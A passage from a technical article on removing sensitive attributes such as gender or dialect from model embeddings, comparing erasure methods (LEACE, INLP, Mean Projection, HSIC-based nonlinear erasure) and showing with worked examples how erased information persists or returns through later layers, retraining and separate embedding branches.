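The edit has replaced x₁ with its best linear prediction from x₂, which has slope Cov(x₁, x₂)/Var(x₂) = 1/2. Since x₂ has zero covariance with the attribute, the new first coordinate has covariance ½ × 0 = 0 with it, so both covariances are zero, as required.

INLP can need extra rounds because a classifier's weights take account of the correlation between coordinates, so they may not point along the difference between the group averages, which is the direction that has to be removed. With the same numbers as above, a least-squares classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1). Removing that direction leaves only x₁ + 2x₂, which still has a covariance of 1 with the attribute. A second round removes that too and leaves nothing of the embedding.

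Removing the difference between the averages directly would give (0, x₂). Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues call this Mean Projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). On word vectors, one such projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less. In our example, its average squared change is 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

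That advantage matters when the later layers stay frozen, because they were trained on embeddings like the original ones. It doesn't matter when a linear classifier is retrained without regularisation. Both (0, x₂) and (x₂/2, x₂) contain exactly the information in x₂, and *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, a classifier retrained this way on either one makes the same predictions. For frozen layers, the paper proposes SPLICE, an edit that also removes the covariance with the sensitive attribute but leaves the covariance with the task label unchanged.

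### Where the linear guarantee stops

The obvious limit is nonlinear probes. On the face embeddings discussed earlier, a neural network predicted gender as well after LEACE as before it.

The proof covers convex losses, which do not include accuracy or AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still rank the groups when their averages are equal. Suppose that two groups are equally large and an embedding is a single number. The number is always 0 in the first group, while in the second it is −1 for three quarters of people and 3 for the rest. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression gives the number a weight of 0. Yet a random member of the first group has a higher number than a random member of the second 75 percent of the time, and a cut-off at −0.5 classifies 87.5 percent of people correctly. A leakage test that relies only on logistic regression would miss this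 difference between the groups.

The averages are also exactly equal only in the data used to compute the edit. They will differ somewhat for new people if that data has few people or many dimensions, and for people from a different source.

### Nonlinear erasure

An early approach to nonlinear erasure applied linear erasure to a richer set of features. A kernel method, for example, implicitly adds nonlinear functions of the coordinates and removes the attribute from the enlarged vector. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that this stops predictors that are linear in those features, but a predictor that combines them nonlinearly can still recover the attribute.

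*Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) compares several edits of GloVe vectors. The paper's own method, IGBP, trains a neural network to predict gender, moves every vector towards the boundary where the network's output favours neither gender, and repeats with a new network. IGBP reduces to INLP when it uses a linear classifier instead of a neural network. The table shows how accurately two new support vector classifiers, one linear and one with a curved boundary, predicted gender after each edit.

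| Method | Linear classifier | Curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| RLACE (linear projection trained against a linear adversary) | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernelised concept erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% |

The kernel method did no better than the linear methods against the curved boundary. IGBP did much better, but a type of classifier it had not trained against still recovered a good deal of the attribute.

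More recent methods try to make the embedding independent of the attribute outright. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC:

HSIC(Z, A) = ‖Cov(φ(Z), ψ(A))‖²,

where φ and ψ turn the embedding and the attribute into long, possibly infinite, lists of features. If φ(z) is just z, a value of zero is the condition that LEACE enforces. With richer features, such as those of a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero only when Z and A are fully independent. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to reduce this quantity while keeping the result dependent on the original embedding and, where available, the task label.

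In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) proposed a simpler design in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. An encoder turns the original embedding X into Z, and a decoder tries to rebuild X from Z and the attribute. Training minimises

‖X − d(Z, A)‖² + λ HSIC(Z, A).

Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, Z doesn't need to carry it, and the reconstruction term encourages Z to keep everything else.

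How much can Z keep? Suppose that X determines A. If Z is computed from X and is independent of A, then

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) = H(X | A) − H(X | Z, A) ≤ H(X | A).

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives this bound for embeddings with finitely many possible values. Simai and colleagues prove that a method attains the bound if X can be perfectly reconstructed from Z and A, because H(X | Z, A) is then zero. Suppose there are eight equally likely embeddings, four belonging to women and four to men. We can pair each woman's embedding with a man's and give both the same new embedding. The four new embeddings reveal nothing about gender, but anyone who also knows the gender can recover the original. The original held 3 bits and the new version holds 2, so the edit removes only the one bit that gender takes up.

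The theorem assumes that Z is independent of the attribute and shows that nothing else need be lost, so it doesn't prove that training has achieved independence. It also assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of the attribute, which is rarely true of people. If three of the four women in the example are nurses but only one of the men is, at least two of the pairs must match a nurse with a non-nurse, and the edit loses information about profession.

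Simai and colleagues tested the method on BERT embeddings of short biographies (the Bias in Bios dataset) and of two sets of tweets. The attribute was gender for the biographies. For the tweets, it was whether the text was in African-American or Standard American English, a stand-in for race. The table shows how accurately three kinds of new probe recovered the attribute.

| Dataset | Majority baseline | Four-layer network | Support vector classifier, curved boundary | Nearest neighbours |
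|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| Tweets, mention task, dialect | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Tweets, sentiment task, dialect | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

These figures are far closer to the baseline than those for the older methods, though the comparison is loose because the data differ. Probes could still predict a person's profession, out of 28, from the edited biographies with 73 to 75 percent accuracy. In the main comparison on the same data, when gender accuracy was about 56 percent, profession accuracy was about 74 percent with Simai and colleagues' method and 56 to 61 percent with the two versions of Obliviator. Simai and colleagues trained five seeds for each setting and reported the one with the best trade-off, so a typical run may do worse.

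Some dialect information remained, however. Independence was tested directly on both sets of tweets by comparing HSIC on held-out data with its values after shuffling the attribute. If the edited embedding were independent of dialect, about one test in 20 would reject independence by chance. With samples of 1,000 tweets, none of the 20 tests rejected it. With 5,000 tweets, 13 of 20 did for the mention task and 10 of 20 for the sentiment task. On the sentiment data, every probe had scored within about one point of the majority baseline, so someone who ran only the probes could have concluded that no dialect information remained. HSIC fell by a factor of at least 67 on both datasets, so the remaining dependence is weak, but the embedding is not marginally invariant.

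### Why removal is often partial inside one embedding

Many edits fail because they target only part of the information about the attribute in an embedding. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two sets of word vectors that other researchers had debiased. One method, Hard-Debiased, removed the component along a "gender direction" computed from pairs such as "he" and "she". The other, GN-GloVe, trained new vectors to concentrate most gender information in the last coordinate.

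Gonen and Goldberg took the words that had the strongest gender associations before debiasing, 500 male and 500 female, and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The groups matched the words' original associations with 92.5 percent accuracy for Hard-Debiased and 85.6 percent for GN-GloVe. A support vector classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy for Hard-Debiased and 96.5 percent for GN-GloVe.

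Gender remains recoverable because removing one direction hardly changes the distances between most words, so words with the same stereotype stay together. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The experiments used words with extreme associations, which are the easiest to classify, so the accuracy would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary. They still show that the gender direction captures only part of the association.

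Picking out individual coordinates works even less well. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, tested SFID on CLIP embeddings of face photographs. SFID finds the 100 coordinates, out of 512, that best predict an attribute and replaces them with neutral averages. A linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell only from 94.66 to 94.04 percent. Its accuracy for race and age also fell by less than one percentage point.

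In a simple model where every coordinate carries an equal, independent share of the gender signal, losing 100 of 512 coordinates would lower the accuracy from 94.7 to about 92.6 percent. The actual drop was smaller, even though SFID had chosen the most predictive coordinates, which suggests that the other coordinates largely duplicate the information in those 100.

Removing directions, each a weighted mix of all the coordinates, was far more effective. When Zhao and colleagues used INLP to find the directions, accuracy at predicting gender was 92.9 percent after removing one, 67.7 percent after five and 59.3 percent after ten. LEACE would need to remove only one direction to achieve linear guardedness for a binary attribute on the data used to fit it, so INLP needed ten because of how it chooses them.

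An edit designed on one dataset may also leave many of the relevant coordinates in another unchanged. When Zhao and colleagues picked the 100 most gendered coordinates separately on two photograph collections, only 40 were the same, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

### The impossibility theorem for deterministic encoders

Cerrato and colleagues give a more fundamental reason for incomplete removal. Their theorem, mentioned earlier, concerns networks in which each layer computes

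zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where Wᵢ and bᵢ are the layer's weights and σ is a one-to-one function such as tanh or the sigmoid. If each layer as a whole is one-to-one, every embedding keeps all of the input's information about A. The proof is short. Someone who knows the embedding can in principle work out the input, and someone who knows the input can compute the embedding, so both are equally uncertain about A. Training can change how the information is arranged but can't reduce it.

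Information preserved under the theorem may still be hard to use. Suppose that the input consists of the attribute A, which is +1 or −1, and an unrelated whole number U, and that the embedding is U + 0.000001 × A. This embedding is one-to-one, so it preserves all the information about A, but an ordinary probe would probably miss it. Rounding the embedding to three decimal places would remove that information completely. The theorem does not apply to rounding because rounding gives different inputs the same embedding.

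Simai and colleagues tested how well a reversible edit hides an attribute, using toxicity rather than a personal characteristic. New probes classified prompts as toxic or non-toxic from a language model's embeddings with 86.8 percent accuracy. An edit that matched the averages and covariances of the two groups' embeddings lowered this to 71.3 percent. Accuracy rose to 84.9 percent when the researchers assumed that an attacker knew the edit and reversed it.

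To test whether the theorem matters in practice, Cerrato and colleagues trained eight fair-representation methods on six datasets, increasing the weight on fairness from 0 to 1. They then used software that searches over many kinds of classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the second-to-last layer. For the methods that add randomness or round their embeddings, the classifiers' performance approached chance at high fairness weights. For the four that do neither, including adversarial debiasing with gradient reversal, it stayed well above chance at many or all weights. They tested one method in both a random and a deterministic version. Both versions used rounded values and came close to chance, so rounding seems to help even without randomness.

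The pattern fits the theorem, but it doesn't show that one-to-one layers caused the leakage. Cerrato and colleagues also tested adversarial debiasing with ReLU, which the theorem does not cover, and it did not consistently remove the attribute either. Both versions may have failed because the adversary used in training was too weak. This matters when choosing a method, because an encoder can leak the attribute even when nothing in theory prevents its removal.

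## Following the attribute into later layers

An attribute that one layer seems to have lost can reappear in a later layer in four main ways: through nonlinear layers, through skip connections that bypass the edit, through attention to unedited words, and through further training. Only further training changes the model's weights, so testing the edited model before that training cannot rule out that the attribute will return this way.

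### Nonlinear layers

Recall the two independent random signs whose product equals A in 80 percent of cases. Call them z₁ and z₂, and suppose now that their product always equals the attribute, so that A = z₁z₂. Neither sign has any covariance with A:

Cov(z₁, A) = E[z₁ · z₁z₂] = E[z₂] = 0,

and likewise for z₂. LEACE therefore leaves this embedding exactly as it was, and a logistic regression still scores 50 percent.

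Now consider the sum of the two signs. It is 2 or −2 when they agree and 0 when they differ, so

A = |z₁ + z₂| − 1.

One ReLU layer can compute this, because the absolute value of any number s is ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s). The layer needs two units:

h₁ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂), h₂ = ReLU(−z₁ − z₂), and A = h₁ + h₂ − 1.

The same logistic regression, retrained on h₁ and h₂, scores 100 percent, although the layer added no information about A.

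A second linear edit would still leave A recoverable. LEACE would subtract (h₁ + h₂ − 1)/2 from both h₁ and h₂, leaving values that depend only on h₁ − h₂. That difference equals z₁ + z₂, so another ReLU layer could take its absolute value and recover A again.

A frozen network will recover the attribute this way only if its weights happen to compute the right combination. It learned those weights before the edit, for its original task, so we should expect recovery mainly for attributes that were useful for that task or closely tied to something that was.

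### Skip connections

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. Each step in a block has a skip connection, so its output is x + F(x), where x is its input. Suppose that an edit changes only F(x) and removes all of its covariance with A. Then

Cov(x + F(x), A) = Cov(x, A) + 0.

The output has the same covariance with the attribute as the input, so if that covariance is nonzero, a linear probe can use it. Editing the sum x + F(x) prevents this because later blocks receive only the edited version.

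*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) shows how much information can take this path. The model is a transformer that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. One property the researchers predicted with linear probes was a galaxy's spatial extent, measured by how much of its light falls outside a small central aperture. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in a property that a probe predicts, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. R² was 0.577 at the input to the first block and 0.903 at its output. Deleting everything the block adds would therefore still leave a probe with an R² of 0.577.

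Deleting part of a block can remove even less of the attribute. The attention step in this block has twelve parallel components, called heads. A probe on the most informative head had an R² of 0.767, and a probe on all twelve had 0.891. A probe on the other eleven heads still had 0.771.

### Attention to other positions

The researchers also applied LEACE to the whole output of the first block, at every position, so no skip connection could bypass the edit. The R² for spatial extent fell from 0.903 to 0.000. After the attention step of the next block, a new linear probe had an R² of 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model. At the end of the network, the figures were 0.913 and 0.936.

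The edit did more lasting damage to information about redshift, which it did not target and which astronomers use to estimate a galaxy's distance. It lowered the R² of a redshift probe at the end of the network from 0.918 to 0.865, while a control edit fitted to shuffled values of spatial extent lowered it only to 0.908.

Spatial extent may have returned so quickly because the researchers fitted both the edit and the probes to the average of the vectors at all 585 positions. LEACE's guarantee therefore covered the average but not the vector at each position. Suppose one position holds the number A and another holds −A. Their average is always 0, but an attention step that weights the first by ¾ and the second by ¼ outputs A/2, which reveals A. The network may also have recovered spatial extent nonlinearly. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* leaves open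 whether the network rebuilt the erased representation or formed a different one.

An experiment on grammatical number (whether a word is singular or plural) gives clearer evidence that information moves between positions. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) gave BERT sentences with the verb hidden and tested whether it assigned a higher probability to the verb form that agreed with the subject. They used INLP to erase number from the vector at the verb's position, one layer at a time. This harmed performance only after the ninth layer. Erasing number in earlier layers made little difference because later layers could copy it from the subject again. Erasing number at the subject's position harmed performance only up to the eighth layer.

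Lasri and colleagues then blocked attention between particular words. Stopping the verb's position from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10 points. When they stopped every word from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by up to about 40 points, so much of the information must have travelled through other words. They had to block attention in several layers at once, since blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect.

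If only one vector is edited, such as the one a classifier will use, and the edit comes before the last few layers, attention may restore the attribute to that vector from the rest of the text. Applying the same edit at every position may not be enough either. BERT represented grammatical number along different directions for nouns and verbs, and a projection that Lasri and colleagues learned from nouns had little effect at the verb's position.

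### Recovery across the layers of BERT

The *Amnesic Probing* experiment, mentioned earlier, measured recovery after edits at many different depths. Elazar and colleagues used the version of BERT with 12 layers and proceeded as follows:

1. Run a text through the first i layers and use INLP to find a projection that removes a property from the vectors at layer i.
2. Apply the projection and let the remaining layers run as usual.
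3. Train a new probe for the property on every later layer.
4. Compare each probe's accuracy with that of a probe on the same layer of the unedited model.

They repeated this for different values of i and for four properties, all linguistic rather than demographic: part of speech (in 12 categories), named entities (such as people and places), the beginnings of phrases, and the ends of phrases.

Part of speech was easy to recover after early edits. When Elazar and colleagues edited any of the first seven layers, probes on the later layers scored only 5.72 to 12.69 points below normal. After edits to deeper layers, the drop was 16.57 to 46.39 points. A probe on the unedited final layer scored 92.34 percent, and always naming the most common category would score 31.76 percent.

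These results are for text with no words hidden from BERT. When the researchers hid the word whose part of speech they were probing, the pattern reversed, and part of speech was hardest to recover after early edits. After an edit at the second layer, probes on the later layers scored only 32.7 to 42.1 percent. The other three properties were also harder to recover after late edits when the words were visible, but showed no consistent pattern when the words were hidden.

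Elazar and colleagues do not explain the reversal. One plausible reason is that the vector of a visible word still identifies the word after the edit. Most words have a usual part of speech, so later layers could recover it from the word itself. For a hidden word, they would have to rely on the context.

It is unclear how far this result extends to gender or race. BERT is trained to predict words, and part of speech helps it do that. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from the final layer, word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.12 to 61.92 percent. Training would therefore have pushed BERT's later layers to compute part of speech. It may have pushed them less to compute a writer's gender, although names and pronouns make the gender of the people in a text useful for predicting words.

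INLP also complicates the results because it removes many directions and may damage the embedding in other ways. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the study with two more precise methods. The table shows its results for removing part of speech from the final layer, with all words visible. The last column shows word prediction after removing the same number of random directions.

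| Method | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction | Word prediction, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 92.44% | 94.12% | – |
| INLP | 240 | 33.91% | 72.95% | 90.21% |
| Mean Projection | 12 | 24.06% | 86.87% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 12 | 25.87% | 90.18% | 93.95% |

All three methods removed the information a linear probe could use, but INLP reduced word-prediction accuracy far more than the other two. The difference was larger with a finer set of 45 part-of-speech labels. INLP needed 765 projections in a 768-dimensional space to remove this label information, and accuracy fell to 14.6 percent. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 4.86 percent. With LEACE, accuracy was 70.96 percent after removing the label information and 94.01 percent after removing random directions. These figures come from single runs, but the gaps are large.

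This matters for the recovery experiment because a low probe score in a later layer may reflect general damage rather than successful removal. A more precise edit leaves more of the embedding intact, so later layers might recover the property even more fully, as they did in the astronomy model. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the layer-by-layer test, so the size of this effect in BERT is unknown. Developers also cannot simply fit a separate eraser to each layer of the unedited model and apply them all at once, because each edit changes what the later layers receive, as *LEACE* points out.

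### Further training

Even if every layer of a frozen model passes a leakage test, someone may later retrain part of it. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) studied this with gender in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained the language model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. They trained one version on a dataset with as many women as men in each occupation.

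To measure bias, they calculated how much more often the model recognised an occupation correctly for one gender than for the other. They then correlated this gap with the percentage of women in the occupation. The correlation was 0.76 for the ordinary model and 0.32 for the one trained on balanced data. But when they retrained only the final classification layer of each model, the correlation for the model trained on balanced data rose to 0.70, close to the ordinary model's 0.78.

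This is persistence, because gender had been in the embedding all along. The balanced data had reduced the bias in the predictions but had not significantly reduced how easily a probe could extract gender, so a new final layer could start using gender again.

Training can also rebuild information after an edit destroys the neurons that carried it. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently each neuron responded to location names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model.

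In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, this pruning reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy at finding names, from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight. The neurons that responded most distinctively to locations were now distributed differently across the layers. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of them, 22 percent. After retraining, its share was 9 percent, and the fourth layer's had risen from 14 to 20 percent. Neurons that took on the concept tended to have responded to related words already. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well.

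This looks like relocation, and Lo and colleagues measured the layers before and after the removal. But their measure ranks neurons relative to others in the same model, and the layers' shares always add up to 100 percent. Pruning the last layer's best neurons could therefore raise the fourth layer's share even if that layer had learned nothing new. The recovery in F1 is stronger evidence that the model relearned the concept, but it doesn't show in which layers.

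It is also unclear how precisely the pruning targeted locations. In DistilGPT2, another of the three models, pruning the location neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The retraining task also explicitly rewarded finding locations. Retraining a model to predict occupations rewards relearning gender less strongly, but still does so because the two are correlated.

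### When the information weakens

Training does not always preserve or restore information. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) examined cases where it does and cases where it does not, using small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The encoder compressed each input of 16 features, most of them zero, into four numbers. After ordinary training, the researchers added a penalty that pushed the output for one target feature towards zero.

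The researchers first kept the encoder fixed during this suppression. The target output became almost useless for detecting the feature, with an average AUROC of 0.505 across 100 models. They then restored a single number, the output's bias, to its earlier value, and the AUROC rose to 0.815.

The output is ReLU(s + b), where s is a score that the network computes from the four numbers and b is the bias. The score still tended to be higher when the feature was present, but b had become so negative that s + b was almost always below zero, where ReLU outputs 0. Raising b made the differences in s visible in the output again. The information was certain to survive in the four numbers because the encoder was fixed.

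A larger output does not by itself show that the attribute was recovered. When the researchers replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the output grew, but the AUROC was only 0.159. In these models, another feature moved the four numbers in exactly the opposite direction from the target feature, and the modified output responded more strongly to that other feature.

The result changed when the encoder could learn during suppression. The table compares the two cases in a separate set of 30 models. Encoder strength is the size of the target feature's weights in the encoder, and the other rows are AUROCs for detecting the feature.

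| Measure | Encoder fixed | Encoder trainable |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder strength | 0.2000 | 0.0023 |
| Output after restoring the bias | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| Logistic regression on the four numbers | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Boosted decision trees on the four numbers | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Boosted decision trees, with noise added | 0.915 | 0.502 |

With a trainable encoder, restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe performed close to chance. The feature's contribution had shrunk by a factor of almost 90. Decision trees could still detect the feature, so the encoder had not deleted it. But adding random noise a tenth of the typical size of the four numbers before suppression brought the trees to chance as well, so the information had become much weaker, not just harder for one kind of probe to read.

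This did not require the penalty on the target output. Samanta and colleagues started with models that had undergone suppression with a fixed encoder, then trained only the other 15 outputs and let the encoder change. The target's encoder strength fell from 0.2000 to 0.0025. When they set the target feature to zero in every training input, its strength stayed at 0.2000, so the decline came from the feature's interference with the other outputs.

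A simplified version of their argument shows why. Let e be the error in one of the other outputs without any influence from the target feature. Let ξ be the target feature minus its average, and let k be how strongly it affects that output. The expected squared error is

E[(e + kξ)²] = E[e²] + 2k E[eξ] + k² Var(ξ).

In these experiments the target feature was independent of all the others, so E[eξ] is zero. Any influence from the target only adds error, so the best value of k is 0. Training therefore pushes the encoder to shrink the feature's contribution.

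A sensitive attribute is rarely independent of everything else a model has to predict. If ξ is correlated with the error, the best value of k is −E[eξ]/Var(ξ), which is not zero, so training favors keeping the attribute. For example, gender is correlated with occupation in the biographies that Orgad and colleagues used, so a model trained to predict occupation from them may keep gender information even if it is never trained to predict gender.

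## Checking the other embeddings of the same model

Many models compute several embeddings. A recommender has one vector for each user and another for each film or song, CLIP has separate vectors for images and texts, and some fairness methods split the representation into one branch for the task and another for the sensitive attribute. Editing one of these embeddings usually leaves the attribute in the others, because the model doesn't compute them from the edited one. A leakage test therefore has to cover every embedding that someone will store, share or use.

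### Designs that give the attribute its own branch

Some methods put the attribute in a second embedding on purpose, in the hope of keeping it out of the first. Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, use a shared encoder with two branches. One produces a target embedding, z_T, for the task, and the other a residual embedding, z_S, for the attribute. Training minimises

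L_T + L_S + λ_E L_E + λ_OD L_OD.

L_T is the loss of a classifier that predicts the task label from z_T, and L_S is the loss of a classifier that predicts the attribute from z_S. L_E applies the attribute classifier to z_T and penalises predictions that favour any group. L_OD pulls each embedding towards a normal distribution with a fixed mean, and the two means are orthogonal vectors, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1).

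The last two terms, L_E and L_OD, guarantee less than they appear to. Training reduces L_E by adjusting both the encoder and the attribute classifier, so the classifier can learn to output equal probabilities for z_T even when z_T reveals the attribute. L_OD constrains the distribution of each embedding but not the relationship between the two. For example, if we add the same random noise to (1, 0) and (0, 1), both embeddings have the intended distribution, but either one determines the other. Sarhan and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality alone does not make the embeddings independent.

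They therefore froze the model and trained a new classifier on z_T. On census records, it predicted gender with 68.3 percent accuracy, against 67 percent for always guessing the more common gender. They explain such results by saying that the sensitive attribute is redirected into z_S. Adding the second branch and its classifier, without L_E or L_OD, reduced leakage from z_T in three of their five datasets, which gives this explanation some support. But they examined z_S only in t-SNE plots and did not train a new classifier on it.

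FairSplit, the method behind the celebrity-photograph example, measures both parts. Its main splitting loss is

ρ_f HSIC(Z_f, A) − ρ_s HSIC(Z_s, A),

where Z_f is the Fair Space, Z_s is the Sensitive Space, and HSIC is the measure of dependence used for nonlinear erasure. Minimising the loss lowers the dependence between the Fair Space and gender and raises it for the Sensitive Space. A mask assigns coordinate j to the Fair Space if

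b_j = V_j(A) / (V_j(Y) + V_j(A))

is above one half. V_j(A) is how much the coordinate varies within each gender, and V_j(Y) is how much it varies within each class of the task.

The mask only compares how much of a coordinate's variance the task label and gender each explain, so it can put a strongly gendered coordinate in the Fair Space. Suppose the task label explains 50 percent of a coordinate's variance and gender explains 40 percent. The variance left is 0.5 within classes and 0.6 within genders, so b_j is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The coordinate goes to the Fair Space, and the HSIC penalty has to remove its gender information.

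The second space seems to make decisions more equal. In predicting attractiveness, an ordinary network had a gap of 52.8 points between men and women. Shkabrii and colleagues reduced it to 26.6 by applying the HSIC penalty to the whole embedding, to 22.2 by adding the mask, and to 18.3 by also training the Sensitive Space to hold gender.

How much sensitive information leaks from the Fair Space depends on the probe and the dataset. On CLIP features, as we saw, the Fair Space hid most gender information from a linear probe but little from a small neural network. Census records show the same contrast. A linear probe's balanced accuracy for gender was 71.7 percent on the ordinary network's embedding and 60.5 percent on the Fair Space, while a neural network's was 79.1 and 78.5 percent. The split reduced leakage to a neural network more on criminal records with four groups defined by gender and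 age. There, the neural network scored 48.5 percent on the ordinary embedding and 35.2 percent on the Fair Space, where chance is 25 percent.

Shkabrii and colleagues present the Sensitive Space as flexible because developers can decide later whether a new task should use it. Keeping it is also the main risk, because anyone who trains a new classifier on the full stored vector can recover the gender information. Developers who don't need the Sensitive Space should delete its coordinates before storing or sharing embeddings.

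### A speech model with two branches

The speech study by Olijslager and colleagues shows that it can be hard to tell whether a split has worked. They trained an encoder on recordings of 8,967 of the 11,209 English speakers they took from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, and kept the rest for validation and testing. They used SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give two altered copies of the same recording similar embeddings and different recordings dissimilar ones. The embeddings are for speaker verification, deciding whether two recordings come from the same person.

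They then added two linear branches to the encoder's output. They trained the demographic branch to predict gender, age group and accent. The residual branch, which they used for verification, had an adversary for each attribute, connected by gradient reversal. A further penalty reduced the covariance between the branches. The table shows the accuracy of probes on test speakers. The branch results are ranges across versions whose demographic branch had 32 to 88 dimensions.

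| Attribute | Share of largest group | Original embedding, linear probe | Original embedding, neural network | Demographic branch | Residual branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 80.0% | 89.7% | 91.0% | 69.5–70.4% | 58.2–69.9% |
| Age (three groups) | 55.5% | 37.9% | 44.8% | 55.5–55.6% | 31.3–43.9% |
| Accent | 51.2% | 26.3% | 30.3% | 38.1–38.2% | 14.1–38.1% |

Olijslager and colleagues conclude that the residual branch consistently reduced leakage and that this design "strongly outperformed adversarial debiasing", but the figures don't establish either claim.

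The first problem is the use of plain accuracy. About 80 percent of the speakers are men, so a gender accuracy near 70 percent is compatible with very different amounts of leakage:

| Correct for men | Correct for women | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.3% | 16.7% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 65.0% | 90.0% | 70.0% | 77.5% |
| 50.0% | 91.0% | 58.2% | 70.5% |

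The last row matches the residual branch's lowest accuracy, and the first row is close to the demographic branch's accuracy. The residual branch could therefore leak more gender information than the demographic branch, which was designed to hold it. Balanced accuracy or AUROC for both branches would show whether it does.

The small size of the demographic branch can't explain the fall in score from 90 to 70 percent, although Olijslager and colleagues suggest that passing gender through a small linear branch limits how well a probe can predict it. A linear probe predicts from a single weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. A linear branch could output that sum as one of its 32 or more numbers, and a probe on the branch would then do as well as one on the original embedding. The branch may instead have trained badly, or the other training goals may have interfered.

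Other accuracy figures suggest that some probes predicted the same label for every speaker. The demographic branch's age accuracy is almost exactly the share of young speakers, so its apparent improvement over the original embedding may mean only that the probe always predicted "young". On a second dataset, of voice commands, a neural network's gender accuracy was 53.43 percent for every random seed and all five strengths of adversarial training. A linear probe on the same embeddings reached 61.8 percent at the weakest strength, so the neural network had missed gender information in those embeddings.

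The comparison with ordinary adversarial debiasing also appears to contain a copying error. For the two weakest adversaries, the published gender results are identical to the original embedding's validation and test results, down to the confidence intervals, so the effect of weak adversarial training is unknown. With the next stronger adversary, a linear probe scored 85.4 percent and a neural network 77.7 percent.

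If the residual branch does leak less, this may be because it contains less information of any kind. Its AUROC for speaker verification was between 0.39 and 0.63 across the 11 versions in the table, and below 0.5 in five of them. Olijslager and colleagues accept that the loss in verification performance was very large. A fairer comparison would be between methods that verify speakers about equally well. The version of the residual branch that verified speakers best had an AUROC of 0.625 and a gender accuracy of 65.0 percent. With the strongest adversary and no split, the figures were 0.621 and 67.5 percent, so the split had little or no advantage at that level of verification performance.

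The study also leaves unclear where the gender information went, because it describes the encoder as trainable in one place and frozen in another. If the encoder was frozen, anyone with access to its output can still predict gender from it with about 90 percent accuracy. The gender information would then have persisted in that output without moving between the branches.

### Probing embeddings together

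Olijslager and colleagues probed each branch separately, but two embeddings that reveal nothing on their own can reveal the attribute together. Suppose that one embedding is a random sign u, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability and has nothing to do with A. The other is v = u × A. Then

P(v = 1 | A = 1) = P(u = 1) = ½,

P(v = 1 | A = −1) = P(u = −1) = ½.

The best possible probe on u scores 50 percent, and so does the best possible probe on v. But uv = u²A = A, so a probe on the pair can score 100 percent. In terms of mutual information,

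I(u, v; A) = I(u; A) + I(v; A | u) = 0 + 1 bit.

Earlier, a nonlinear probe could recover the attribute from two such signs in one embedding, but a linear probe could not. If the signs are in separate embeddings, no probe trained on either embedding alone can recover it, however powerful.

Keeping the two branches uncorrelated doesn't help. If the groups are equally large, the covariance of u and v is E[u²A] = E[A] = 0, so a covariance penalty like the one in the speech study would be zero. Replacing it with HSIC would make no difference, because u and v are also independent.

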